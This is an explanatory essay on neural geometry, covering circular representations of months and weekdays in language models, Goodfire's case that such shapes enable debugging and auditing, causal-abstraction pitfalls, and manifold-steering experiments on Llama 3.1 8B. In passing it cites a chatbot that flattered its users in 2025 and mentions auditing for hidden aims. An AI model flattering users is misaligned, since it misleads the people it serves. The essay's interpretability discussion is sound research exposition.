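# Using neural geometry to debug, audit and reshape trained models: the engineering vision and its prerequisites

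## What neural geometry is and who proposes to build on it

Neural geometry is the study of the shapes that form inside a neural network during training, without anyone designing them. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in space, just as two numbers give a location on a map. A list of four thousand numbers is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. If researchers project the points for the twelve months onto a suitable plane, they see a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. Goodfire's May 2026 post *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists many more examples, including years of history, which lie on a smooth curve in language models, and colours, which lie on a surface organised by hue, saturation and lightness in image models.

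The post opens Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), in which the company's researchers propose using such shapes to understand and control AI systems.

### Basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a series of layers, often several dozen, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. An *activation* is the list of numbers that one layer produces at one token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, the list has 4,096 entries, so each layer represents the word "March" in a given sentence as one point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

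A *representation* is the way activations encode a piece of information, such as which month a sentence is about. A *computation* is the set of operations that turns some representations into others. For example, to complete "Four months from January is", a model has to combine its representations of "four" and "January" into a representation of "May".

The simplest kind of representation is a *direction* in activation space. To find one for truthfulness, researchers average the activations for several true statements and subtract the average for similar false ones. *Steering* means changing the activations while the model runs in order to change its output, usually by adding such a direction. Some concepts, such as the months, lie on a *manifold*, which is a smooth curve or surface. Steering can then follow the manifold instead of moving in a straight line.

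A *probe* is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read one piece of information from activations. For example, given enough activations labeled with the correct month, a probe can learn to identify the month from new ones. This shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. *Activation patching* tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on "Two days from Monday is" and "Two days from Friday is", copy part of the activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday.

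A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs less guidance than a probe, which requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. One feature might be active on the names of German cities and almost nothing else. Finally, *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, uses fewer resources to train a model further by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, the addition can be the product of two thin tables containing 65,536 numbers in total.

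### Concepts as straight lines, and the circles that do not fit

Steering with arrows and SAEs both lean on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that each concept has its own direction and that distance along it gives the concept's strength. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for an input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ measures how strongly the concept applies. The activation for a French text about a dog includes the French direction plus the dog direction. Since a model has more concepts to store than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and they interfere with one another a little. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

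The best-known early evidence that the picture is incomplete comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They split the hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that an activation is a sum of a few of these. They disputed only the first. (The word "linear" causes trouble here. A circle lies in a flat plane, and some researchers would count that as linear. Engels and colleagues and Goodfire both mean the narrower thing, one concept to one line.)

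Under the definition used by Engels and colleagues, a circle cannot be broken down into two simpler features, one across and one up. A two-dimensional feature breaks down into simpler ones if, after some rotation and shift, its two coordinates are statistically independent, or if it splits into parts that never occur together. A month at angle $\theta$ has coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Knowing one nearly determines the other, so they are not independent, and both are non-zero for eight of the twelve months. The circle meets neither condition, however the axes are rotated.

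To find such features, they grouped SAE directions that point in similar ways and looked at the activations each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they found circles for weekdays and months. They picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye. Automatic scores based on the definition later ranked those circles 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups, which is good but not decisive. They say they do not know why they found so few other shapes they could interpret.

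To test whether models use these circles, researchers posed 49 weekday questions ("Two days from Monday is") and 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. The researchers then fitted a probe that maps activations at the day or month token onto a circle, moved the point to a different day or month, and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the whole layer did. So for this kind of question, the circle contains most of the information the model needs about the starting day or month. To show this, the researchers had to supply the task, the labels and the assumption of a circle. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions right, about what guessing would give.

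Points on the circle between the seven days may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation for Monday towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which they read as a sign of continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The shifts were real but never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the weekday's activation halfway round to the next day changed the model's guess at a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Time of day seems to have its own direction, and the ring is better described as seven separate states placed in a circle.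 Gupta and colleagues add that weekdays are themselves discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may turn out differently.

The shape of a given concept can also change with the question. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) fitted lines, circles and clusters to the same activations and compared the errors. Dates fitted a circle best when the question was who did something first, and clusters when it was about seasons. Adding noise to the directions that hold the shape made the models' answers worse, while adding the same amount to random directions had little effect. This is good evidence, from a group outside Goodfire, that the models use these shapes, although the method can only choose among shapes that researchers propose.

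### Why months form a circle

The explanation starts with counting words. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other in text and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$ alone. The quantity

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would have it. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give every word a single list of numbers, learn from this table alone. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on an earlier proof that the coordinates such models learn are the table's leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers over the words that the table, applied as a matrix, merely multiplies by a constant; the constant is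 the eigenvalue.

Now suppose that for two months $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so that January and March have the same value as October and December. Call that value $C(d)$ for a distance of $d$ months. Each row of the 12 by 12 table is then the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves. Apply it to a cosine that goes round $n$ times a year:

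$$\sum_{j} C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi n j}{12} = \lambda_n \cos\frac{2\pi n i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_n = \sum_{d} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi n d}{12}$$

The result is the same cosine multiplied by $\lambda_n$. The sine terms cancel because $C$ is the same forwards and backwards. A sine wave of the same frequency is also multiplied by $\lambda_n$, so for $n$ from 1 to 5 the waves come in pairs.

An example with invented numbers shows which pair has the largest eigenvalue. Suppose $C$ is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every month of distance. The constant pattern has eigenvalue 2.95, but subtracting the average removes it because it is the same for all months. The once-a-year pair has eigenvalue 1.98, the twice-a-year pair 0.98, and the next pair 0.61. The two largest coordinates of month $i$ are therefore proportional to $\cos(2\pi i/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi i/12)$, which place the months on a circle.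 The faster waves add smaller wobbles in further dimensions, which is why three-dimensional plots of these curves show ripples. For years of history, which do not loop back to the start, the same reasoning gives an open curve.

Karkada and colleagues found that the assumption held well in real text. The predicted curves closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models, but the proof covers only the word embeddings. Large models also adjust a word's representation to its context. "May", for example, can be a verb or a month, and when the prompt makes clear which is meant, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

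One result in the paper surprised me less after the explanation than before it, so to speak.

The circle survives when the researchers delete every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia table. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" often appears near "December" and "beach" near "August". Because the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary, deleting the 144 month-to-month entries barely changes the leading waves. A few strongly seasonal words are enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" don't help recover it.

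Prieto and colleagues found the same circle with a different method. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of text, and trained a small network to compress that record into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. The network arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" on December's side. This arrangement is efficient when space is limited, because the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". In networks with more space, the months' directions were closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

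Circles also arise where the data contain no such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers that wrap round, as on a clock face, and another to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Although no pair of inputs occurred more often than any other, a circle formed in the first network and a map in the second, because the tasks call for sines, cosines and coordinates. Keeping only the directions that hold these values left accuracy at about 94% for addition and 93% for the city task. Removing them cut it to 3% and 22%. So a circle may be a by-product of which words occur together, or it may be the quantity a network calculates with, and distinguishing the two takes an intervention on the network, not just a plot.

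### Goodfire and its aims

The goal of engineering models from the inside is older than the work on geometry. When Goodfire announced its first $7 million of funding in August 2024, it described its product as tools to "understand, edit, and debug AI models". *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, compared fixing models with fixing software. A programmer can trace an application's failure to a line of code, but a company whose chatbot turns out to flatter its users, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, can mostly only retrain it on different data and test again. Ho wanted the equivalent of a debugger for models, along with ways to compare two versions of a model and to remove unwanted mechanisms. He also wrote that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour such methods can explain.

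Goodfire sells interpretability work, the study of what happens inside networks, and its researchers produced much of the evidence for its own proposal. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, as Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced, and PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI* quotes it on a "model design environment" that it runs with customers. Independent evidence for the circles comes from the groups around Engels, Prieto, Karkada and Tiblias, which work at universities and, in one case, partly at Google DeepMind. The claim that circles lead to dependable engineering does not have the same independent support.

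The 2026 series added that claim. Its first four posts, all from May, cover the general case for geometry, steering along curves, a mechanism for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, and how to recover curves from SAE features, which tend to split them into pieces. The opening post compares geometric structures to a computer program's data structures and places studying them "on the critical path" to models that engineers can debug, audit and reshape.

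Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata starts from single neurons, the individual units of a network, rather than from curves. In October 2026 he argued that neurons are far easier to read than the field had believed. He estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that understanding part of what a neuron does is far from a guarantee that the picture is complete.

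## The argument from full knowledge to reliable engineering

Goodfire makes its case for geometry as an engineering tool in a few paragraphs of the series' opening post. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A network's computations produce its behaviour.
2. Computations take in representations and produce new ones, much as a sorting program works on lists and other data structures. So nobody can fully understand the computations without understanding the representations.
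3. Engineers who fully understood both could know exactly when a model will fail, debug it, audit it with confidence and reshape its training.
4. Many representations are curved.
5. So understanding neural geometry is on the critical path to those four abilities.

One claim is that full knowledge would be enough for reliable engineering, and another is that engineers cannot get full knowledge without geometry. Either could be true without the other. A team might need geometry for full understanding and then find that full understanding still doesn't reveal failures in advance. Or full understanding might deliver everything Goodfire hopes for, but be achievable without geometry.

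The claim that geometry is necessary is also limited to *full* understanding. Goodfire compares trying to understand a model without geometry to working out how a laptop sorts numbers without knowing what bits are, but grants that a person could still "make progress". Partial understanding may be enough for a team with one bug to fix, and researchers at Google DeepMind argue for settling for it.

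A set of features can describe a curve without identifying it as one. In one of the post's examples, words that sound alike, such as "fire" and "higher", lie near each other on a single curve, which 23 SAE features together reconstruct. One feature is automatically labelled as words beginning with "Hor", and another as the word "correlation". An engineer with all 23 directions technically has the curve, but not the short description that they all concern how words end. Geometry is necessary here only if understanding requires more than a long list of fragments.

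### A short description that still predicts

Anyone can download the eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B, read every activation and run the model to find out what it will output. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) starts from the same situation. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and researchers can have a complete description of the trained network. Yet they understand the code that trained it far better than they understand what it has learned.

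"Fully understood" must therefore mean more than having the facts. One common proposal is that understanding involves compression. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a system as having structure if its generating process takes fewer bits to state than the observations do. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) uses the example of Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws, and discusses why some compressions are more illuminating than others. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file of Llama's weights is smaller than the weights but explains nothing. A useful description has to be short, use terms a person can reason with, and predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

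These demands conflict. "It adds the numbers and wraps round" is a short description of how Llama 3 8B answers the calendar questions of Engels and colleagues. It fails to predict only one of the model's 144 month answers, but 20 of the 49 weekday answers. An engineer could add those cases as exceptions, but each one makes the description longer, and with enough of them it becomes a table of the model's answers. A short description of what a model does well tends to leave out the failures the engineer wanted to foresee.

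Some failures do follow from a mechanism, though. Llama places a number on several circles at once, each with a different period, and Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests why it needs the circles with small periods. The numbers 16, 17 and 18 lie very close together on the circle with period 100, and a circle with period 2, which separates odd from even, helps to distinguish them. Goodfire calls this an open question, but if the explanation is right, a fault in the odd-even circle should produce answers that are off by one, and an engineer could predict that before seeing any wrong answers.

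### What complete knowledge leaves unpredicted

Programmers have complete descriptions of their programs, in languages designed for people to read, and they still ship bugs. The Heartbleed flaw was in the public source code of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, from March 2012 until its disclosure in April 2014. The fix added a missing check on the length of a request. Access to the code didn't let anyone foresee the failure, but it made debugging quick once someone had found the flaw. Full knowledge of a neural network might well help in the same way, making failures quicker to fix without letting anyone foresee them.

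Rice's theorem, from 1953, sets a logical limit too. It states that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it ever prints the word "attack". For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

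Rice's theorem has less force for language models than it seems to. A single pass through a model always finishes, and inputs have a maximum length, so in principle someone could try them all. In practice there are too many. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which gives roughly $10^{102}$ different prompts of twenty tokens. The theorem does apply to a model that runs in a loop with tools and unlimited external memory, because such a system can execute arbitrary programs. But even then, it doesn't rule out proofs about one particular program. In 2009 researchers proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires, though they had a specification to work from and had written the kernel with a proof in mind.

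Language models mostly lack a specification of correct behavior, and without one, "failure" has no fixed meaning. A model's answers about months can be checked against the calendar, but there is no comparable standard for how readily a chatbot should agree with its user.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a network that is shown two shapes and two faces. (Atticus Geiger is also an author of Goodfire's post.) It has to decide whether the shapes match, whether the faces match, and whether those two verdicts agree. Suppose it wrongly judges that one pair of faces matches. We could say that it runs the right algorithm but misrepresents that pair, or that it flawlessly runs a slightly different algorithm in which that pair counts as a match. The algorithm with the built-in exception fits the network better. To call the answer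 an error, we need a definition of the task from outside the network, and such definitions are usually vague in borderline cases.

Geiger and colleagues add that engineers often want to know what a system will do after further training. An account of the present network isn't enough to predict this without some knowledge of how the network learns. This requirement is a particular problem for the promise of reshaping training.

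### The laptop and the microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017) have already run something close to Goodfire's laptop experiment. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so the researchers could check the methods' findings against how it actually works. They used a simulation of its 3,510 switching transistors that was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every wire and alter any transistor, which is roughly the access interpretability researchers have to an open model.

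First they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Of the transistors, 1,565 made no difference when disabled, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 stopped exactly one. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, which one game happens to need at that moment and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to call one that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

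Other methods went wrong in subtler ways. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording plotted were directly connected to that brightness. The researchers also compressed the activity of the whole chip into six components. One closely followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important to the machine, but finding them gave the researchers little idea of how it processes information.

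The study partly supports the laptop analogy. Jonas and Kording write that the most obvious help would have been better theory. By their account, if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them, and understanding binary encoding would have made the search feasible. Goodfire's researchers similarly say they would not have found Llama's addition mechanism without earlier work showing that language models represent numbers on circles.

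But the same facts also raise problems for the programme. The clock component was a correct discovery about the chip's internal structure, made without labels, but it was not very informative, and a curve found in a language model could be equally uninformative. Also, the knowledge of adders would have come from chip designers rather than from the experiment. Nobody designed Llama's internals, so no designer can supply that knowledge, and the network may not divide into parts as neatly as a processor does.

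Jonas and Kording mention two practical tests of understanding that suit an engineering project: whether someone can repair a broken system, and whether they can describe a part accurately enough for a synthetic replacement to do its job.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

*Causal abstraction* is the standard way to test a hypothesis about the algorithm inside a network. A researcher changes an intermediate value in the hypothesized algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output.

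The difficulty lies in "corresponding". The network has no variable with a name on it, so researchers need an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that translates an activation $h$ into new coordinates $z = \phi(h)$, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. They then use activation patching in these coordinates, taking the variable's from a source input and the rest from a base input, and translate back:

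$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(z_{\text{variable}}^{\text{source}},\; z_{\text{rest}}^{\text{base}}\big)$$

The network then continues from $h'$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which its answer agrees with the algorithm's. Researchers usually train $\phi$ to maximize this agreement, a method called distributed alignment search. Most restrict $\phi$ to rotations because they assume the network stores information linearly.

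Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, which is true of text. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. For each output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also be big enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

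The reason is that an activation can identify its input, like a serial number. If no two inputs share an activation, a sufficiently complex map can recover the input from the activation, look up what the algorithm would output, and send the point to an activation that makes the network produce that output, so the map itself contains the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as extreme overfitting.

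They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Using flexible non-linear maps, the researchers matched this algorithm to untrained models from the Pythia family with 100% accuracy. They could also match it to the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

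That is a problem for anyone who treats a successful intervention as proof of a mechanism. But two details of the experiments suggest a possible solution. First, as the largest model trained, simpler maps became sufficient, but linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end, when the model could do the task. Second, when the researchers tested a map on sentences with names that were not in the map's training data, its accuracy was low.

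#### Possible replies

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps isn't safe either. Its deliberately silly example is a rule that a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are". English has no such rule, so a competent model shouldn't follow it. But Pythia 1B has one direction that separates the two kinds of subject and another that pushes the verb towards the plural. A map that links these directions makes the model behave under intervention as though the rule existed.

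They found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B. Schoolchildren adding 27 and 64 carry a one, and other researchers had proposed a carry variable in the model as a plausible hypothesis. Pure rotations could not find it. A rotation plus a linear adjustment in just two dimensions could: the researchers replaced "carry" with "don't carry", and the tens digit of the answer tended to fall by one, as the algorithm predicts. Then they deleted both dimensions. Accuracy on addition went from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them. (Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, as the paper notes, which makes this strong evidence and not proof.)

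In the post on addition, Goodfire writes that "the proof is in the steering". After the carry experiment, I don't think steering alone can prove Goodfire's account of the adder. The account has other support, since individual neurons show the same periodic firing patterns across four tasks. Goodfire also reports that its steering enlarged the circles to many times their natural size, and calls its account "compelling, but incomplete".

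I think Geiger and colleagues give a better reply. They accept the theorem and agree that, in a minimal sense, every network implements every algorithm, but they argue that most of these matches explain nothing because they don't predict behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she uses a general "same or different" step, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If she can't, the researcher was wrong about what she learned. The low accuracy on unseen names suggests that testing on new inputs can detect at least some of the maps that contain their own answers.

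Researchers could also penalise complicated maps, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers studying probes faced the same question years earlier and never settled it.

This problem is more serious for some curves than for others. The original theorem poses little threat to the circle of months, because a linear map is enough to pick out the circle's plane. Geiger and colleagues, who count such circles as linear, knew of no example of a pretrained language model storing a variable non-linearly in a way that affects its output. The risk grows when a curve winds through many dimensions and researchers fit a flexible function to it. They should report how flexible the function was, test it on examples left out of the fit, and show that the same procedure fails on an untrained copy of the model.

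Geometry also has its own advantage here, because some shapes can be predicted without looking at any model's answers. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months this way, from word statistics. Such a shape can't be an artefact of fitting a map to behaviour, but researchers still have to show that the model uses it.

### Five prerequisites

If the argument is to deliver what it promises, researchers have to be able to do five things.

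1. **Find structures without being told what to look for.** Months have labels and a known order. An unexpected failure or a hidden aim has neither, and the people studying the chip missed its adders because they didn't know to search for them.
2. **Show that the model uses them.** The chip's brightness-tuned transistors and Llama's false carry variable both looked convincing until someone checked.
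3. **Know the operations on them.** A circle of months doesn't say whether the model adds, counts or looks up the answer, and each of these would fail on different questions.
4. **Know how much behaviour the account leaves out.** Otherwise nobody can tell whether the exceptions are one question in 144 or 20 in 49.
5. **Change them without side effects.** A repair that breaks something else is a poor repair.

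Goodfire's four promises don't all need the whole list.

| Promise | Needs most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee failures | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The failure hasn't happened yet, so no example shows where to look |
| Debug | 2, 3, 5 | A known failure narrows the search, and the repair has to be clean |
| Audit with confidence | 1, 2, 4 | A clean result means little if the unexplained part could hide the problem |
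| Reshape training | 2, 5 | Engineers can choose a target they already know, but must control what else changes |

All four also need a specification, which no study of a network's internals can supply. The table makes debugging and reshaping look easier than they are, because a search for side effects covers only the behaviour someone thought to test. Still, an engineer can make real progress on either with one well-understood structure. Foreseeing failures and auditing are qualitatively harder, because both require some assurance about the parts of the model that nobody has explained.

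## Steering a model along a curve: weekdays and a simulated car

If a model uses a curve, moving its activation along that curve should change its answers in an orderly way. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing the outputs of steering along curves and along straight lines. Most of the experiments ask Llama 3.1 8B simple questions with one-word answers: which day is four days after Monday, which month is four months after January, which letter comes two places after M, and how old Bob is if he is five years older than Alice. There are 49 questions about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters and 909 about ages. The experiments examine how Llama represents the answer, not how it calculates it.

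### Fitting the curves

For each question, the researchers record the activation at the last token in layer 28 of the model's 32. They reduce its 4,096 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. Then they average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday. This gives seven averages for the weekdays and 91 for the ages from 10 to 100. They then draw a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through every average. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and has two ends for letters and ages.

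The outputs get a curve of their own. For a weekday question, the researchers treat Llama's output as a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. To measure how far apart two such lists $p$ and $q$ are, they use the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The square roots make a change in a small probability count for more than an equal change in a large one. A rise from 0 to 1% changes the square root by 0.1, while a rise from 50% to 51% changes it by 0.007. This suits the task because when Llama answers "Wednesday", it gives much of the remaining probability to nearby days, and these small probabilities put the average outputs in order around a loop.

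### Two routes from Monday to Thursday

To steer from Monday to Thursday, the researchers replace the activation with a point on a path between the two averages, $h_0$ and $h_1$, run the remaining layers and read off the output. They repeat this for 50 points along the path. In linear steering the path is a straight line, with $t$ going from 0 to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{lin}}(t)=(1-t)\,h_0+t\,h_1$$

In *manifold steering* it follows the fitted curve:

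$$\pi_{\text{man}}(t)=s\big((1-t)\,u_0+t\,u_1\big)$$

Here $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the two days' positions along the curve (angles, for weekdays), and $s$ maps each position to a point in activation space.

Suppose the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are then $6\pi/7$ radians apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only $\cos(3\pi/7)\approx 0.22$ from the centre. That midpoint is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from the farthest, Saturday. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, so the midpoint isn't close to any day. The midpoint of the curved route lies on the circle, 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday. The choice of route hardly matters over a short distance, because halfway from Monday to Tuesday the straight line is still 0.90 from the centre.

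Llama behaved much as the example suggests. Steering along the curve shifted probability from each day to the next. When steering followed the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line, tokens that aren't days sometimes had more probability than any single day.

The table gives the results of three tests on each task.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
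|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight lines | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Energy, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Energy, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse test, path found from outputs ($R^2$) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
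| Reverse test, straight line ($R^2$) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The correlations relate the distance between two answers in activation space to their distance along the output curve, and involve no steering. In activation space, the straight-line distance between two ages is a poor predictor of how differently the model answers, but the distance along the curve is an excellent one.

*Energy* measures how unnatural the steered outputs are. At each of the 50 points, the researchers take the steered output $p$, find the nearest output $q$ on the curve of normal outputs, and calculate

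$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

The energy is the sum over all the points. On average, it was 2.8 times lower on the curve than on the straight line. The ratio is similar for all four tasks, but straight-line steering does modest damage on weekdays, the usual example, and much more on ages. The sum inside the logarithm is an overlap that equals 1 when two outputs are identical. Dividing the energies by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap on weekdays of about 0.98 for the straight line and 0.99 for the curve, compared with 0.76 and 0.90 on ages.

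In the reverse test, the researchers chose a route along the output curve and used an optimiser to find activations that produce it. The optimiser started from a straight line and had no information about the activation curve, yet its path bent towards that curve. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that the path lies exactly on the curve. When the concept was age, the value was 0.47, which is better than the straight line's 0.24 but still a weak match. The score also ignores movement in directions that the activation curve doesn't span, so the full paths may be further from the curve than these values suggest.

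Both routes end at the same point, though, so an engineer who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can replace the activation directly with Thursday's average. The curve helps when someone wants a value between two days, but it isn't clear that weekdays have such values. Gupta and colleagues found that the ring of days looks more like seven separate states than a continuous scale.

### A grid of words and a car in a valley

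Word statistics can explain why weekdays form a loop, but not a shape that Llama builds from a single prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues borrowed a task in which unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", sit on a 5 by 5 grid. The prompt is a random walk of 2,048 words, each next to the previous one on the grid, and Llama must predict which word could come next. By the end, its activations form a curved sheet laid out like the grid. The sheet bulges because a random walk visits the inner points more often than the edges.

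Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to the sheet, using the true grid coordinates. Distances along this surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a larger cylinder of 9 by 9 words, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. When they steered up or down the grid, the predicted word's horizontal position barely changed, and vice versa. This is some of the paper's best evidence on the fifth prerequisite, changing one thing without side effects, although the only side effect considered is a shift in the other coordinate.

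For a test outside language, the researchers trained a small network on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The network is a *world model*, which predicts the next video frame from the current frame and an action. Its encoder compresses each frame into 64 numbers. As the car's position changes, these numbers trace a curve that folds back on itself, so the points for the wall at one end and the goal at the other lie close together.

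The researchers steered the encoder's activation from a position near the bottom of the valley to one near the goal and turned 20 points along the way back into pictures. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car looked blurred or ambiguously placed, then jumped to its destination. Position is continuous, unlike weekdays, so this example better shows why one might want the points in between.

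The pictures are also better evidence than the accompanying statistics. The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances in "behaviour", compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But the appendix defines the car's behaviour as a list of probabilities calculated from how close each of the encoder's activations is to the typical activation for each position. This calculation doesn't use the part of the network that draws the frames. Both distances therefore come from the same activations, so a close match between them shows little.

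### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers supplied a lot of information in advance. They grouped the activations by correct answer, put the letters and ages in order, and labelled every video frame with the car's position. For weekdays and months, they could read the order from the first two principal components, but they still needed labels to average the activations. Finding such curves without labels is a separate problem. The tasks were also unusually easy to interpret, because the answer to a question about weekdays is a weekday. Wurgaft and colleagues say that concepts such as refusal and sycophancy remain to be tested, and that they changed only final answers, whereas the most interesting uses would change intermediate quantities in a calculation.

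Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the same work, calls the match between activations and outputs striking because the two shapes "need not align at all". The match would be more persuasive at an earlier layer. After layer 28, at the last token of the question, Llama has only about three layers left before it produces the answer. If those layers mostly turn similar activations into similar outputs, the two curves will match whatever happened earlier in the network. According to the appendix, the researchers chose a late layer to make sure the geometry was fully computed, but they include no comparison with earlier layers. Engels and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They changed the circle in early layers and the answers changed accordingly, but they only moved between existing days and months.

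Some of manifold steering's advantage over linear steering may come from disturbing less of the activation. The researchers replaced all 4,096 numbers of the activation when steering linearly, but only the 64 principal components when steering along the manifold, keeping the rest of the prompt's own activation.

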